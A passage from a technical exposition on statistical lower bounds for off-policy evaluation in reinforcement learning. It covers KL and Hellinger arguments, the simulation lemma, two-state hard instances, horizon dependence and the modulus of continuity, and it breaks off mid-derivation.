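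A change at one state-action pair adds to the KL divergence only through visits to that pair. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use this in a related problem, where a learner explores an MDP to find a good policy. Each episode of their construction has one decision that matters, in which the learner tries one of $m$ combinations of time, state and action. Each combination leads to a good or a bad final state with equal probability, except that one may lead to the good state with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. Over $T$ episodes, some combination gets at most $T/m$ visits on average. For $\varepsilon\le\tfrac14$, the KL divergence per visit is at most $4\varepsilon^2$, so an improvement of order $\sqrt{m/T}$ at the least-visited combination is hard to detect. The relevant sample size is the number of visits to the changed pair, which can be far smaller than the number of transitions in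 the log.

### Perturbations of size 1/N and 1/√N

A simpler argument bounds the dataset TV by adding up the per-step TVs. We can generate one log from each kernel jointly, so that their next states agree as often as possible. If the per-step TV is at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair, two logs that have agreed so far differ at the next step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that they differ anywhere, which bounds the dataset TV, is therefore at most $N\varepsilon$.

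The bound is correct, but it stays below ½ only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2N)$. It is loose because the argument treats the first disagreement between the logs as if it revealed the true kernel. When the probabilities are near ½, one patient who recovers in one log but not in the other gives almost no evidence about which kernel is true.

The chain rule allows much larger changes. For a fair coin and one with bias $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, the KL divergence over $N$ tosses is at most $4N\varepsilon^2$. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two dataset distributions is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2N}$, which is at most ½ when $\varepsilon \le 1/\sqrt{8N}$.

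| Tosses | Largest shift from adding per-step TV | Largest shift from KL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.00035 |

In the coin problem, the shift is also the value gap, so summing the per-step TV distances gives only a lower bound of order $1/N$ on the error. This leaves open whether some estimator could halve its error with twice the data. The KL argument rules this out because it gives a lower bound of order $1/\sqrt N$, the same order as the error of the fraction of heads.

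No better formula based on per-step TV alone can close this gap. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that for $N$ independent observations with per-step TVs $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$,

$$0.17\,\min\Big\{1,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\Big\}\ \le\ \text{dataset TV}\ \le\ \min\Big\{1,\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i\Big\}.$$

If every $\delta_i$ is $1/N$, the two sides differ by a factor of order $\sqrt N$, and examples exist for both orders. Probabilities 0 and $1/N$ give a dataset TV above 0.63, while $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2N}$ and $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2N}$ give at most $1/\sqrt N$. The per-step TV is $1/N$ in both examples, so it does not by itself determine even the order of the dataset TV.

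A formula that also uses the probabilities themselves can do so. For $N$ independent yes-or-no outcomes with probability $p$ or $q$, Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give one that is correct up to constant factors. It depends on the per-step TV, $\delta=|p-q|$, and on the average of the two probabilities, $\bar p=(p+q)/2$:

$$\min\Big\{1,\;N\delta,\;\delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{4\bar p(1-\bar p)}}\Big\}.$$

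For probabilities near ½, the denominator is about 1, so the last term applies and the dataset TV grows as $\sqrt N$. The middle term, the sum of per-step TVs, is smaller only when the outcome is so rare (or so nearly certain) that $4\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is below $1/N$. The less likely outcome would then appear about once or not at all in a log, and a single appearance can be strong evidence.

The Hellinger distance also captures this difference. Its square is

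$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P,Q)=1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}.$$

For independent observations, the sum on the right is the product of the sums for each observation, so the squared distance between two datasets of $N$ observations is at most $N$ times the squared distance for one. Balakrishnan and Tong (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, combine this with the inequality $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt2\,\mathrm{Hel}$ to prove lower bounds. The squared distance is 0.00005 for the recovery rates 0.50 and 0.51, and 0.005 for side-effect rates of 0 and 0.01. Avital and colleagues note that the number of observations needed for a fixed level of confidence is of order $1/\mathrm{Hel}^2$, which is 20,000 in the first case and 200 in the second.

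KL divergence can be infinite when some outcomes are possible under only one of the distributions, but Hellinger distance is still useful in that case. KL is easier to use for trajectories, because its chain rule doesn't require independent observations.

### Keeping relative changes small

The chi-square bound on KL shows why the two examples differ. For yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities $x$ and $y$, *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* uses it in the form

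$$\mathrm{KL}(x\|y)\ \le\ \frac{(x-y)^2}{y(1-y)}.$$

The squared difference is multiplied by 4 when $y$ is ½ and by about 101 when $y$ is 0.01, and the multiplier grows without limit as $y$ approaches 0. A change of 0.01 is much easier to detect when $y$ is near 0 than when $y$ is ½ because it is a larger fraction of $y$.

The remedy is to limit the relative change. Suppose that at every pair, and for every next state that $p$ allows,

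$$\left|\frac{p'(s'|s,a)}{p(s'|s,a)}-1\right|\le\eta,$$

and that $p'$ gives probability zero to every next state that $p$ rules out. The chi-square divergence of $p'$ from $p$ is the average of the square of this relative change, so it is at most $\eta^2$. KL is therefore at most $\eta^2$ per visit, and the expected visit counts add up to $N$, so the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)\ \le\ N\eta^2.$$

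With $\eta=1/\sqrt{2N}$, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between the two dataset distributions to at most ½. This bound holds for any number of states and any behaviour policy, including one that adapts to the data.

For 1,000 transitions, $\eta$ is about 0.022, so a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.511 and one of 0.01 only to 0.0102. This limit is stricter than necessary for rare outcomes, because chi-square divergence averages the squared relative change and gives rare outcomes little weight. Raising 0.01 to 0.0122, a relative change of 22%, adds the same divergence as raising 0.50 to 0.511.

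For the datasets to be hard to distinguish, the relative change from $p$ to $p'$ must shrink as $N$ grows, or apply only to outcomes so rare that the chi-square divergence stays of order $1/N$. Requiring the ratio $p'/p$ to be at most a constant, such as 2, is not enough. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 have a ratio of 2, but with a thousand observations the total variation distance between the datasets is about 0.8.

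Duan and Wang's lower bound shows why a small per-step TV does not by itself make two datasets indistinguishable. They describe the set of nearby instances by a per-step TV of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of features in their linear model. Summing this over $N$ transitions gives $\sqrt{dN}$, which is useless as a bound on the TV between datasets because that TV cannot exceed 1. Many kernels within that per-step distance are easy to distinguish from the original. The one they construct is hard to detect because each change is proportional to a probability that the original kernel already assigns, and they then control the likelihood ratio directly.

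Limiting relative changes also restricts which MDPs can form a hard pair. If an action always leads to the same next state, this method cannot change the transition, because its probability is already 1 and no other next state is available. One can instead add a new outcome with probability of order $1/N$. The exponential bound on TV given earlier still works for such changes. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018) states it as an error probability of at least $\tfrac14e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ for any test in one of the two cases. In the side-effect example, KL is 10.05 when the kernel that rules out the side effect comes first, and infinite in the other order. The finite value gives a bound of about 0.00001, roughly a quarter of the best achievable error probability.

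The smaller scale is sometimes a real feature of the problem. Balakrishnan and Tong compare two location-estimation problems with $N$ observations each. With normally distributed noise, shifts of order $1/\sqrt N$ are hard to detect. With uniform noise on an interval of length 1, a shift of $\delta$ makes a fraction $\delta$ of each distribution's outcomes impossible under the other, so only shifts of order $1/N$ are hard to detect. The best estimators achieve errors of these orders, so the uniform problem is easier.

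### Independent transitions, episodes and one long trajectory

The chain rule applies however the data are collected, but the expected counts depend on the sampling scheme, and some schemes add another term. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes several schemes. In a fixed design, the state-action pairs are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't depend on the kernel, so a pair's expected count is $N$ times its probability. With $K$ independent episodes, a pair's expected count is $K$ times its expected number of visits in one episode, and dependence between steps of an episode needs no correction.

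Liu's main model for data from an existing policy is a stream of transitions that restarts from the starting distribution with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. The stream contains at most $1+N(1-\gamma)$ segments on average, and each segment visits a pair $d(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$ times on average, where $d$ is the discounted occupancy. Hence

$$\mathbb E[n(s,a)]\ \le\ \Big(N+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)d(s,a).$$

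With $\gamma=0.9$ and 1,000 transitions, the expected count is at most 1,010 times the occupancy. The KL divergence therefore depends on coverage almost as it does in a fixed design.

Theorists often simplify further by assuming that the $N$ transitions are independent and that their starting pairs come from the behaviour policy's occupancy. Liu avoids this model for reference data because the occupancy itself depends on the kernel. Each starting state results from earlier transitions that the log doesn't contain, so it provides information about the kernel beyond that in the recorded transition. In a log of trajectories, the chain rule already accounts for this information, but with independent transitions the proof must add the KL divergence between the two occupancies for every observation. Omitting it would make the datasets look more alike than they are, and the resulting error floor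 could be too high.

In the clinic, the extra term raises the KL divergence by about a fifth. It can be far larger in a system that changes slowly. For example, under one model a machine might switch between two modes with probability 0.001 per step in either direction, while the alternative model raises the probability of leaving the first mode to 0.002. The long-run share of time in the first mode is then one half under the first model and one third under the alternative. A single observation of the mode at a random time contributes about 0.059 to the KL divergence, roughly 380 times as much as a recorded transition does on average.

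A single long trajectory has this extra term at most once. Duan and Wainwright (2022), in *Policy evaluation from a single path*, start the path from the chain's stationary distribution, its long-run distribution over states. The starting state then provides information about the kernel, but every later state is the outcome of a recorded transition. Their data come from the policy being evaluated. In simulations averaged over 5,000 trials, they compare one path with independent transitions. When their method's function class contained the true value function, the two kinds of data gave very similar errors in large enough samples, even for a slowly changing chain. Otherwise, the single path gave larger errors, and the difference was larger for slower chains.

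When the dataset is one long path, KL can also be a poor guide to the dataset TV, because the chain rule uses only average counts. Suppose the path enters one of two regions with equal probability and never leaves it, and the kernels differ in only one region. The KL divergence grows with $N$, but the dataset TV never exceeds ½, because half of all logs contain no transitions from the region where the kernels differ. With many independent episodes, each episode is a new chance to enter that region.

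The choice between more patients and longer follow-up also depends on whether one kernel describes every patient. Hu and Wager review results for MDPs in which $K$ trajectories of length $T$ give an error of order $1/\sqrt{KT}$ for a policy's long-run average reward, provided the states mix quickly enough and the logged data overlap sufficiently with the target policy, so adding trajectories and lengthening them improve the rate equally. But if patients differ permanently in how they respond, estimating the average for the whole population adds an error of order $1/\sqrt K$. Longer follow-up does not reduce that error, because it provides no information about patients outside the sample.

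## How a small change in transitions becomes a large change in value

In a hard pair, the kernels $p$ and $p'$ typically differ by only order $1/\sqrt N$ at each state-action pair. But the target policy may encounter a changed probability at every step, and one transition can determine its rewards for a long time afterwards. The value can therefore change far more than any single probability does.

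### The value-difference identity

Let $V_h$ and $V'_h$ be the target policy's value functions under $p$ and $p'$. The two instances have the same rewards, which cancel in the difference. Adding and subtracting the term $p'V_{h+1}$ gives, for any state $s$,

$$V'_h(s)-V_h(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}\Big[(p'-p)(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')+p'(s'|s,a)\big(V'_{h+1}(s')-V_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the effect of using $p'$ for one step and $p$ from then on. The second is the original difference one step later, averaged over the next states that $p'$ produces. We can substitute the formula into itself until the last step, after which both value functions are zero. Only terms of the first kind remain:

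$$v'-v=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}d'_h(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[p'(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a)\big]V_{h+1}(s').$$

Here $d'_h$ is the target policy's occupancy at step $h$ under $p'$. The equation is the value-difference identity, often called the simulation lemma. Ren and colleagues prove it by the same substitution, with an extra term for differences in expected reward.

In the clinic, the intensive course cures with probability 0.5 under $p$ and 0.6 under $p'$. Under $p$, a cure in the first month adds 1.5 expected healthy months (2 for a well patient minus 0.5 for an ill one), so the first month contributes $0.1\times1.5=0.15$ to the difference in value. In the second month, 40% of patients are still ill under $p'$, and a cure adds one healthy month, which contributes $0.4\times0.1\times1=0.04$. A cure in the third month comes too late to count. The total is 0.19, the difference between the value under $p'$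 (1.44) and the value under $p$ (1.25).

The occupancy comes from one kernel and the value function from the other, in either order. With the occupancy from $p$ and the value function from $p'$, the contributions are 0.14 and 0.05, which sum to 0.19. Taking both from $p$ gives 0.20, which is only a first-order approximation.

For discounted rewards, the same argument gives

$$v'-v=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d'(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[p'(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a)\big]V(s'),$$

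where $d'$ is the discounted occupancy under $p'$. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, write this in matrix form and use it to analyse the plug-in estimator. If $p'$ is the fitted kernel $\hat p$, the identity gives the plug-in estimator's exact error from misjudging the transitions. The same formula thus underlies both the upper and the lower bounds.

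Adding a constant to $V$ does not change a perturbation's effect on value, because the probabilities in each kernel sum to 1. A perturbation changes the target policy's value only if it moves probability between next states with different values, at state-action pairs that the policy visits. The KL chain rule instead weights these pairs by how often the behaviour policy visits them.

### The largest gap for a given total variation

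Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the per-step TV is at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the change in expected next-state value is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The identity then gives

$$|v'-v|\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the amount of reward that can depend on a single transition, and the other is the effective number of steps at which the change acts. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits this kind of inequality to Kearns and Singh (2002). The 2023 paper's version has twice the constant but averages the TV over the state-action pairs the policy visits, so differences at unvisited pairs do not affect the bound.

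The inequality becomes useless when $\varepsilon$ is large compared with $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, it allows a gap of 18, although no value can exceed 10. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the usual recursive proof, which lets the two processes drift apart by another $\varepsilon$ at every step, even after the total exceeds all the available probability. They instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, which keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its size per step. For equal rewards, their bound is

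$$|v'-v|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is 6.4 in the example. A two-state pair attains it exactly. In one instance, a state with reward 1 lasts forever. In the other, the process leaves that state with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and never earns anything again. The leak has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness that better value predictions must come from a better training objective for the simulator, since a sharper analysis of the gap cannot supply them.

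However, this pair is a poor choice for a statistical lower bound, because a single recorded exit from the state rules out the instance in which the process never leaves it.

### A two-state example

Let the process start in a state with reward 1. At each step it stays there with probability $p$, and otherwise it moves to a state with reward 0 and remains there. There is only one action, so the target and behaviour policies are the same, and all the difficulty comes from the horizon. The value satisfies $V=1+\gamma pV$, hence

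$$V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma p}.$$

Take $\gamma=0.9$ and compare $p=0.90$ with $p'=0.91$. The values are $1/0.19\approx5.26$ and $1/0.181\approx5.52$, a gap of about 0.26. The identity shows where this comes from. Staying rather than leaving is worth 5.26 under $p$, so the shift of 0.01 adds 0.053 to the expected next-state value. Under $p'$ the process makes 5.52 discounted visits to the rewarding state, and the discount contributes one more factor of 0.9. The product is

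$$V'-V=\gamma(p'-p)\,V\,V'\approx0.9\times0.01\times5.26\times5.52\approx0.26.$$

A change of one percentage point in the probability thus moves the value by about 26 times as much.

Suppose the log contains 900 transitions out of the rewarding state. Transitions from the other state have the same distribution in both instances, so they don't help distinguish them. The KL divergence of $p'=0.91$ from $p=0.90$ is about 0.00057 per visit, or 0.52 in total, and Pinsker's inequality limits the dataset TV to about 0.51. The probability version of the two-point bound then implies that every estimator has an error of at least 0.13 with probability at least 0.24 in one of the two instances. Using the actual TV, which is about 0.39, would raise that probability to 0.30.

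The plug-in estimator uses the recorded fraction of stays as $\hat p$. When $p=0.90$, the standard error of this fraction is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/900}=0.01$, which equals the difference in $p$ between the two instances. The resulting value estimate has an expected absolute error of about 0.2, while the expected-error version of the bound gives a floor of about 0.064. The two-point argument is therefore loose by a factor of about three, as it was for the coin.

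### Choosing the exit probability

Write $q=1-p$ for the exit probability and let $N$ count only transitions out of the rewarding state. The data cannot reliably detect a shift in $p$ of about one standard error, $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$. The derivative of the value with respect to $p$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma p)^2$. Multiplying the two gives the order of the unavoidable error:

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma+\gamma q)^2}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}.$$

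A small $q$ makes the value more sensitive to $p$, because the process stays longer and each exit loses more value. It also makes $p$ easier to estimate, because a very rare event has little variance. The table shows the trade-off for $\gamma=0.99$ and 10,000 visits.

| Exit probability | Value | Change in value per unit change in $p$ | Standard error of $\hat p$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
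| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.0050 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 83 | 0.0030 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.0010 | 2.5 |
| 0.0034 | 75 | 5,570 | 0.00058 | 3.2 |
| 0.0005 | 95 | 8,990 | 0.00022 | 2.0 |

If we treat $1-q$ as 1, the product is largest at $q=(1-\gamma)/(3\gamma)$, which is about 0.0034 here. At any exit probability of order $1-\gamma$, the derivative is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ and the standard error is of order $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)/N}$. The error is therefore of order

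$$(1-\gamma)^{-2}\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{N}}=(1-\gamma)^{-3/2}N^{-1/2}.$$

Estimating the value to within $\varepsilon$ requires $N$ of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}\varepsilon^{-2}$. Moving from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ therefore multiplies the required data by about 1,000 for the same absolute accuracy. The largest possible value also grows tenfold, so the same accuracy relative to that maximum requires only 10 times as much data.

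The calculation requires $N$ to be well above $1/(1-\gamma)$. With fewer visits, a log may contain no exits, and the shift would no longer be small compared with $q$.

Lobel and Parr's pair, which adds a small leak to a state that otherwise lasts forever, gives a smaller value gap than this pair. At $\gamma=0.9$ and 900 visits, the leak probability can be at most about 0.0008 if the dataset TV is to stay within 0.51. The value gap is then 0.07, compared with 0.26 for the pair with exit probabilities of 0.10 and 0.09. In general, the leak gives a gap of order $(1-\gamma)^{-2}/N$, which is smaller than the other pair's gap by a factor of order $\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)}$.

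### Bounds for many states

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved the cubic dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a longer version followed in 2013. A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the analyst requests. Their task was to estimate the optimal Q-function, meaning the Q-function of the best policy, to within $\varepsilon$ at every pair. For $m$ state-action pairs, the best earlier bounds left the number of samples between orders $m/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ and $m/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. With confidence $1-\delta$, they proved upper and lower bounds of order

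$$\frac{m}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}.$$

Their lower bound uses many copies of the two-state example, one for each action in a set of starting states, with $p=(4\gamma-1)/(3\gamma)$. This choice gives the exit probability $1-p=(1-\gamma)/(3\gamma)$, which maximizes the error above. The proof uses the likelihood ratio to compare $p$ with a slightly larger probability, much as Duan and Wang later did. After the first action, the process reaches states with only one action, so every policy has the same Q-function, and policy evaluation is as hard as estimating the optimal values.

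The matching upper bound rules out a worse rate in any other MDP, because the one-step variances cannot be large at every step. Their discounted sum equals the variance of the whole discounted reward, which is at most $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$. Spread over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, a typical one-step variance is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. The one-step error is then of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/2}N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is now the number of samples per pair, and multiplying by the number of steps gives $(1-\gamma)^{-3/2}N^{-1/2}$. A cruder analysis that allows a one-step error of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1}N^{-1/2}$ at every step gives an exponent of 2 instead of 3/2.

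The constants in the two bounds are far apart, at 68 in the upper bound and 1/8,100 in the lower. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later extended the lower bound from errors below a constant to errors up to order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the scale of the values themselves. Model-based evaluation matches this bound up to logarithmic factors over that whole range. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) determined the minimax number of samples up to absolute constants in one standard version of the simulator setting, for both discounted and average rewards.

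Pananjady and Wainwright treat policy evaluation directly. They fix the policy, which leaves a chain of $D$ states with rewards, and observe $N$ next states and noisy rewards from each state. For the largest error over all states, they prove a lower bound of order

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log D}{N}}\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}+\varrho\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ bounds the mean rewards and $\varrho$ is the standard deviation of the reward noise. The plug-in estimator matches it up to constants once $N$ exceeds order $\log D/(1-\gamma)^2$. Reward noise costs less than uncertain transitions by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ at equal scale, because a misjudged reward only adds the same mistake at each visit.

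The factor $\log D$ comes from requiring accuracy in every state at once. Pananjady and Wainwright obtain it by combining $D/2$ copies of the two-state chain and applying Fano's method, with a different copy perturbed in each instance. They note that this step is unnecessary for bounding the error in the value at one fixed state.

They also show how much the rate depends on the instance. In one family of two-state chains, the second state has reward $1-(1-\gamma)^\alpha$ instead of 0. Leaving the first state then lowers the value less, and the predicted error is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-(1.5-\alpha)}$. They simulated $\alpha=0$, 0.5 and 1 with 10,000 samples per trial and 1,000 trials per setting, and the fitted exponents agreed well with the prediction. For another chain, with three states, the plug-in error grows only as $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is ten times smaller than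 the worst-case rate, so the same accuracy takes a hundredth of the data.

### Why the horizon disappears when total reward is at most 1

The horizon $H$ cancels out of Ren and colleagues' lower bound, even though a small change in transitions still causes a large change in value. For $K$ episodes with total reward at most 1, the bound is of order $1/\sqrt{Kd_m}$, where $d_m$ is the smallest share of the data at any state-action pair. An accuracy of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires on the order of $1/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. Their hard pair is again the two-state example, now with reward $1/H$ per step and an exit probability of order $1/H$. The derivative of the value is of order $H$, and $n$ visits determine the exit probability to within order $1/\sqrt{Hn}$, so the error is of order $\sqrt{H/n}$. A log of $K$ episodes contains $n=KHd_m$ visits, which makes the error of order $1/\sqrt{Kd_m}$.

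For instance, over 100 steps with reward 0.01 per step, exit probabilities of 0.010 and 0.009 give values of about 0.634 and 0.661. Over 1,000 steps with reward 0.001 per step, exit probabilities of 0.0010 and 0.0009 give about 0.632 and 0.660, almost the same gap. If each episode starts in the rewarding state, it includes about 63 visits to that state in the first case and 632 in the second. In both cases, about 63% of episodes include an exit. Each episode also adds about 0.0034 to the KL divergence in both cases, because the longer episodes contain ten times as many transitions but each transition is about a tenth as informative.

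The powers of the horizon $H$ differ because the reward scale and the unit of data differ. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, dividing all rewards by $H$ makes the total at most 1, but an original accuracy of $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon/H$ after rescaling. This multiplies the required number of episodes by $H^2$. Counting transitions instead of episodes multiplies the sample size by another $H$.

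| Rewards | Episodes needed | Transitions needed | Transitions needed, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 per step | $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ | $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Total at most 1 | $1/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ | $H/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1}/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |

So the cubic and the horizon-free rates describe the same difficulty. The number of state-action pairs still matters through $d_m$, which is at most one over that number.

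Ren and colleagues prove their upper bound under an assumption that limits only the total reward. The bound therefore covers a treatment programme that gives a reward of 1 for recovery at the end and nothing before. A theorem that requires every reward to be at most $1/H$ does not cover this case, and rescaling the rewards to meet that requirement would bring back a factor of $H^2$.

Ren and colleagues point out that the lower bound for evaluation is the same when the kernel can change from step to step, even though $H$ kernels must then be estimated from the log instead of one. With a single kernel, the same estimation error recurs at every step, so the total error grows as $H$. With $H$ separate kernels, each has only a fraction $1/H$ of the data, which makes its error $\sqrt H$ times as large. But these errors are roughly independent, so summing them adds only another factor of $\sqrt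 H$, and the total again grows as $H$.

### Known transitions and an unknown context

The same amplification occurs when the analyst knows the transition rules exactly but not how often outside conditions arise. *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) studies processes in which a new context appears before each action, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The policy cannot influence this distribution, but the contexts can affect both rewards and transitions. In ride-hailing, for example, the state is the position of the fleet and the context is the next customer's request.

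Their hard pair for policy evaluation is equivalent to a machine that earns 1 per step until a power surge destroys it. The analyst knows that every surge destroys the machine and nothing else does, and is uncertain only about the probability of a surge. Averaging over contexts gives the two-state example, with the probability of no surge in place of $p$. A change in the context distribution therefore changes the averaged kernel, so the value-difference identity applies.

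With $\gamma=0.9$ and a target accuracy of 0.1, the construction compares surge probabilities of 1/18 and 1/20. For a machine that is certain to survive the first step, the values are 7.00 and 7.21. These differ by more than 0.2, so an estimate within 0.1 of the truth identifies the surge probability. Estimating the value this accurately with probability at least 5/6 in both cases requires at least 966 observed contexts. In general, the number required for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is at least a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-3}\varepsilon^{-2}$, whether the analyst draws the samples before or after learning which state and context to evaluate.

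Pla and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, the number of samples it needs does not grow with the number of states, because the known rules make it possible to work out from each observed context what would have happened in every state. If the transition rules are also unknown, their evaluation method needs on the order of $|\mathcal X|(1-\gamma)^{-3}\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples in advance, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of states, and a further $(1-\gamma)^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ for each state and context it evaluates. Neither amount depends on the number of possible contexts, and they prove matching lower bounds for this combination.

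## Finding the hardest perturbation near a given MDP

In the earlier examples we guessed the hard pairs, such as two coins with close biases or a state with a well-chosen exit probability. For a given MDP we can instead compute the hardest alternative. We fix an instance $M$ with kernel $p$, limit how distinguishable the two data distributions may be, and look for the kernel $p'$ within that limit that changes the target policy's value the most.

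### The modulus of continuity

The largest achievable gap, as a function of the budget, is the modulus of continuity. *Generalized van Trees inequality* (2024) credits Donoho and Liu, in work from 1987 and 1991, with using it to explain minimax rates geometrically. If $P_M$ is the distribution of one observation under $M$, the modulus is

$$\omega(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{|v(M)-v(M')|:\ \mathrm{Hel}(P_M,P_{M'})\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

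Here both instances vary over the whole class, while the local version fixes one of them at the given MDP. For $N$ independent observations, choosing $\varepsilon$ as a small multiple of $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the total variation distance between the two dataset distributions well below 1, and the two-point method then gives a lower bound on the error of order $\omega(1/\sqrt N)$.

The rate depends on how fast $\omega(\varepsilon)$ shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Shifting a fair coin's bias by $\delta$ gives a squared Hellinger distance of about $\delta^2/2$, so $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the lower bound is of order $1/\sqrt N$. In the earlier example of uniform noise, a shift of $\delta$ gives a squared distance of exactly $\delta$, so $\omega(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^2$, which matches the $1/N$ rate.

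Slower rates are possible. Suppose a study examines each patient once, at a random time, and records only whether the patient has already relapsed. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2019) uses the modulus to recover the known rates for this problem. Under smoothness conditions, the best error is of order $N^{-1/3}$ for the probability of relapse by a fixed date and $N^{-1/2}$ for the mean time to relapse. The probability is harder to estimate because it can differ between two relapse distributions that differ only near that date, where few examinations fall. If $\omega(\varepsilon)$ doesn't shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$, no amount of data can bring the error to zero, and econometricians call the problem ill-posed.

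### When two instances give the right rate

A two-point bound is always valid but may be far too low. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that it has the right order when the data are $N$ independent observations, the target is a linear function of their distribution (up to a constant), and the class of distributions is convex. Under some further technical conditions, and with chi-square divergence replacing the squared Hellinger distance in $\omega$,

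$$\frac{\omega(1/\sqrt N)^2}{(1+\sqrt e)^2}\ \le\ \text{minimax squared error}\ \le\ \omega(1/\sqrt N)^2.$$

The two sides differ by a factor of about 7, whatever the dimension of the problem.

The upper bound comes from estimators that average some function $g$ over the observations. The root-mean-square error of such an estimator is at most its bias plus its standard deviation, and the best $g$ minimizes the worst case of this sum. A minimax theorem allows swapping the minimum over $g$ with the maximum over distributions. The swapped problem, which is the dual of choosing $g$, is to find the hardest pair, and its optimal value is the modulus.

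Donoho and Liu's 1991 theorem gives the same rate for linear targets, using a binary search for the value that runs a hypothesis test at each stage. It also covers losses other than squared error, but it assumes that $\omega(\varepsilon)$ behaves like a power of $\varepsilon$ near zero, and its constants may depend on the problem. It therefore applies to one fixed problem as $N$ grows, but not when, for example, the number of states grows too.

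OPE over several steps doesn't meet the convexity condition. With a known behaviour policy, the value is linear in the distribution of whole trajectories, which is why importance sampling works, but the class of these distributions is generally not convex. If half the patients follow one MDP and half follow another, the mixture is generally not an MDP, because a patient's early outcomes help predict later ones even given the current state. The class of transition probabilities can be convex, but the value is not linear in them. If the intensive course cures with probability $q_1$ in the first month and $q_2$ in the second, its value over three months is $2q_1+(1-q_1)q_2$, which contains the product $q_1q_2$.

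Close to a given MDP, the value is almost linear in the transition probabilities, because the product of two changes of order $1/\sqrt N$ is only of order $1/N$. We can therefore find the hardest perturbation by hand.

### Solving the design problem

Consider a finite MDP with horizon $H$, known rewards and a transition kernel that may vary by step. Each combination $x=(h,s,a)$ of step, state and action has its own row of next-state probabilities. Let $d(x)$ be the target policy's occupancy of $x$, and let $w(x)$ be the expected share of the $N$ logged transitions that start at $x$. Assume that $w(x)$ is positive wherever $d(x)$ is.

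Write the perturbed kernel as $p'(s'|x)=p(s'|x)\,[1+g_x(s')]$. The relative change $g_x$ must average to zero under $p$, or the new probabilities would not sum to 1. For small changes, the KL divergence of a row is about half its chi-square divergence, so the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|P')\approx\tfrac12\sum_xNw(x)\,\mathbb E_x[g_x^2],$$

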